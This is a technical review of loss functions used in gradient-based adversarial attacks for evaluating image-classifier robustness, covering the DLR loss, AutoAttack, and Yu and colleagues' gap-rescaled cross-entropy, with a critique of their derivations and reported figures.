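### The logit-ratio loss

Multiplying a classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predicted labels, so a good robustness test should not depend on their scale. But scale can greatly affect a cross-entropy attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used one on a network trained with neural level sets, a method that controls where the decision boundaries lie. Nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant was enough to make the attack far more effective.

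They proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which an untargeted attack maximises:

$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the loss unchanged. The denominator can't be the top-two gap, because the loss would then equal −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient. Margin-based calibration avoids this problem with a stop-gradient.

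For the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$, with the first class as the true one, the loss is −0.8 and its gradient is

$$(-0.02,\ 0.10,\ -0.08,\ 0).$$

The attack raises the runner-up and lowers the third class, but hardly lowers the true class. This changes as the runner-up catches up with the true class. At a tie, the attack lowers the true class as strongly as it raises the runner-up, and no longer lowers the third class. Classes ranked fourth or lower have no influence. In the targeted version, the numerator is $z_y - z_t$, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth.

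Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 defended models, using an attack that reduces its step size when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

They blame the Carlini-Wagner loss's dependence on scale, but that is hard to reconcile with the sign method, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of this loss's gradient unless the gradient becomes too small to store. The difference may come from the third logit.

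The cross-entropy attack sometimes overestimates robustness by much more than the averages suggest. One network trained without adversarial images had 89.5% robust accuracy against cross-entropy but 0% against the targeted DLR attack.

Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks in a test called AutoAttack. It runs a cross-entropy attack, a targeted DLR attack against nine classes, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models without randomness, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

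### Dividing by the gap

Yu and Xu wanted to keep the softmax, so that every class still contributes, but avoid its rounding errors. Their loss has the same formula as margin-based calibration, with the gap detached. While the model still classifies the input correctly, $1-\tilde p_y$ is at least 0.269, and 32-bit rounding changes it by less than one part in a million.

They ran 100 iterations of a sign attack with momentum and a shrinking step size. The next table gives the robust accuracies from the 2025 follow-up by Yu and colleagues, which adds a version with a computed factor $t^*$. The first six rows are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the results of an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

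| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | Divided by gap | With $t^*$ | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled data | 89.69% | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.73% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.25% | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
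| Fast adversarial training | 83.34% | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 60.38% | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 62.56% | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

On the level-set network, dividing the logits by the top-two gap lowers the measured robust accuracy by 39 points and brings it within 0.4 points of the much longer ensemble. Most of this network's gaps are in the thousands, so the ordinary cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero for most images. The Carlini-Wagner loss does equally well here, so avoiding the softmax is enough, and including the extra classes in the loss adds nothing.

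The 79% shows what can go wrong in a test, but the original paper on this defence reported a robustness of 43.17%. Its test therefore can't have failed as badly as the plain cross-entropy attack does.

For the other defences in the table, apart from MMA training, dividing by the gap gives a robust accuracy 1.9 to 3.8 points lower than cross-entropy does. It also beats the Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses on all these defences, and those two losses sometimes do worse than cross-entropy. The drop is less than one point for some other models, including nearly all the digit classifiers.

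These differences are calculated from the accuracies because some of the differences printed in the paper are wrong. For one defence based on data augmentation, the accuracies are 67.27% and 64.57%, a difference of 2.70 points, but the paper prints 2.80.

The gradient of a margin loss can still vanish. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, uses the difference between two softmax probabilities instead of two logits. The attack does well on most of these models but leaves the level-set network at 79.69%. The gradient of a probability vanishes when the softmax saturates, just as the cross-entropy gradient does. The attack's extra term, which rewards moving away from the original probabilities, depends on the same saturated values.

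### Does rounding explain the smaller corrections?

Yu and Xu attribute the smaller corrections to rounding too. They looked at images that the TRADES network still classified correctly after the cross-entropy attack but misclassified after the attack with the rescaled loss. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell almost to zero within a few iterations and then stayed slightly positive. They suggest that the relative rounding error grows near the decision boundary.

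Their other results don't support the rounding explanation. More precise arithmetic should then help, but plain cross-entropy gave nearly the same robust accuracy in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They also varied the rescaled lead from about 0.1 to over 100. The attack worked best near 1 in all three formats, and more precision only raised the lead at which it failed.

With hypersphere embedding, another defence, the top-two logit gaps are all below 1, so $1-p_y$ is at least 0.27 and 32-bit rounding is negligible. Dividing the logits by the gap still lowered the measured robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%, the second-largest correction on CIFAR-10, after the level-set network's.

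Momentum doesn't explain the gain either. On the TRADES network, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points both with and without it. (The table with these results names the level-set network in its caption, but the accuracies match TRADES, so the caption is probably swapped with that of a neighbouring table.)

The remaining explanation is that rescaling gives the attack a better direction. Yu and colleagues give a ten-class example in which the true class has a logit of 3.8, the runner-up 3.6 and the third class 2.5. Under ordinary cross-entropy, 62% of the upward push goes to the runner-up and the rest to classes much further behind. Dividing the logits by the top-two gap of 0.2 raises the runner-up's share to 99.6%. Concentrating the push this way makes sense when the runner-up has nearly overtaken the true class, and spreading it across other classes could explain why ordinary cross-entropy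 stalls just short of the boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner loss pushes up only the runner-up class from the start, so the attack may commit too early to a class that it can't make the model predict. Dividing the logits by the gap spreads the push over more classes when the gap is large and concentrates it on fewer near the decision boundary. Croce and Hein found that attacking nine classes in turn beat an untargeted DLR attack with five random restarts on nearly all the CIFAR and ImageNet models. This suggests that the initial runner-up is often the wrong choice, although the targeted attack had nine runs instead of five. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

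Yu and Xu tested the effect of the number of classes by scaling up the logits until the weaker classes' probabilities rounded to zero. They found that the attack became stronger as more classes remained. But this changes the scale along with the number of classes. Keeping only the top two of the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$ requires scaling them until the first leads the second by about 83, and $p_y$ rounds to 1 well before that. The attack with few classes may therefore be weak because the softmax is saturated.

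Small logits can also weaken cross-entropy attacks. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021), one of 19 defended networks had logits so close to zero that its top probability never exceeded 0.51. Its robust accuracy under a cross-entropy attack was 52.34%. Dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplying by a constant let the same attack reduce this to 18.29%.

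Schwinn and colleagues explain that the softmax makes all the probabilities similar, so the loss hardly changes between iterations. Such small logits have the same effect on direction as a very high temperature. But the softmax can't be the full explanation for this network, because the Carlini-Wagner loss doesn't use it and still left the network at 47.78%.

### Replacing the factor 1 with a computed one

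Yu and colleagues tried to derive the best rescaled lead instead of choosing it by experiment. If the rescaled lead is $t$, the logits are multiplied by $c = t/m$, and the push on the true class has magnitude

$$g(t) = c\,(1-p_y^{(c)}),$$

where $p_y^{(c)}$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. They assume that the rounding error has a fixed absolute size, so the relative error is smallest where $g$ is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

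$$t^* = \frac{m\,B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_y)}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_y)\,e^{c(z_j-z_y)}.$$

The derivative is correct, but this is not an explicit solution, because $B$ and $S$ depend on $c$ and therefore on $t$. The paper treats them as constants when it describes the function $h(t) = B^2 - B + cS$ as linear and steadily decreasing. With two classes,

$$h(t) = e^{-t}\,(1 + e^{-t} - t),$$

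which is neither. It crosses zero at about 1.28, keeps falling until about 2.2 and then rises back towards zero. There is still only one maximum of $g$ in this case, but finding it requires a numerical method.

The paper doesn't describe how it solves for $t^*$, and the choice of method matters. With two classes the formula reduces to $t = 1 + e^{-t}$. Substituting $t = 1$ on the right gives 1.37, and substituting each new result soon leads to 1.28. With 999 rivals that have equal logits, the formula becomes $t = 1 + 999e^{-t}$, whose solution is about 5.4. Repeated substitution from $t = 1$ now alternates between about 368 and 1 and never converges. A rescaled lead of 368 would also make the gradient zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

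Even the correct solution enlarges the gradient by less than 4% with two classes. The increase is much larger with 999 equal rivals, but a larger gradient is not necessarily more accurate. Floating-point numbers keep roughly the same number of significant digits at any size. Multiplying the gradient by $c$ therefore also multiplies the error from $1-p_y$ by $c$, so the relative error stays the same. At $t = 1$ that error is already negligible.

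The measured gains are correspondingly small. In most of the tests, $t^*$ lowers robust accuracy by 0.1 points or less compared with $t = 1$. On the level-set network, the gain is 0.03 points, or three of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The largest clear gain is 0.19 points, for MMA training, and $t^*$ does slightly worse than $t = 1$ on the two ImageNet models. The attack by Sriramanan and colleagues also beats $t^*$ on both ImageNet models and on two of the three CIFAR-100 models, although the paper describes its own loss as better on every model.

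The 2025 paper also describes a new schedule for the step size, which seems to matter more than $t^*$. With the fixed factor 1, robust accuracy on the larger ImageNet model was 29.60% in the 2023 paper and 30.06% in the 2025 paper. With $t^*$ it was 30.08%. The figures for cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR are identical in both papers despite the new schedule, so they were probably copied from the 2023 paper.

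### Errors that rescaling leaves in place

Some models still look too robust after rescaling. For MMA training, which tries to move the decision boundary away from each training image, the attack that divides by the gap gives a robust accuracy of 47.24%, while the ensemble gives 39.76%. On digit classifiers, Croce and Hein often got the lowest robust accuracy from the random search, which needs no gradient.

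Rescaling also can't help if the gradient carries no useful information. One defence that Croce and Hein tested makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Its accuracy was 39.99% under the cross-entropy attack and 32.34% under targeted DLR, but the random search reduced it to 20.44%. A longer search on 500 images lowered it to 8.0%.

The rescaled loss adds little to an ensemble of attacks. When Yu and Xu put their loss into AutoAttack, the measured robust accuracy of what appears to be the level-set network fell from 40.22% to 39.89%. In a single-step attack on the same network, the loss lowered measured robust accuracy from 79.83% to 49.76%.
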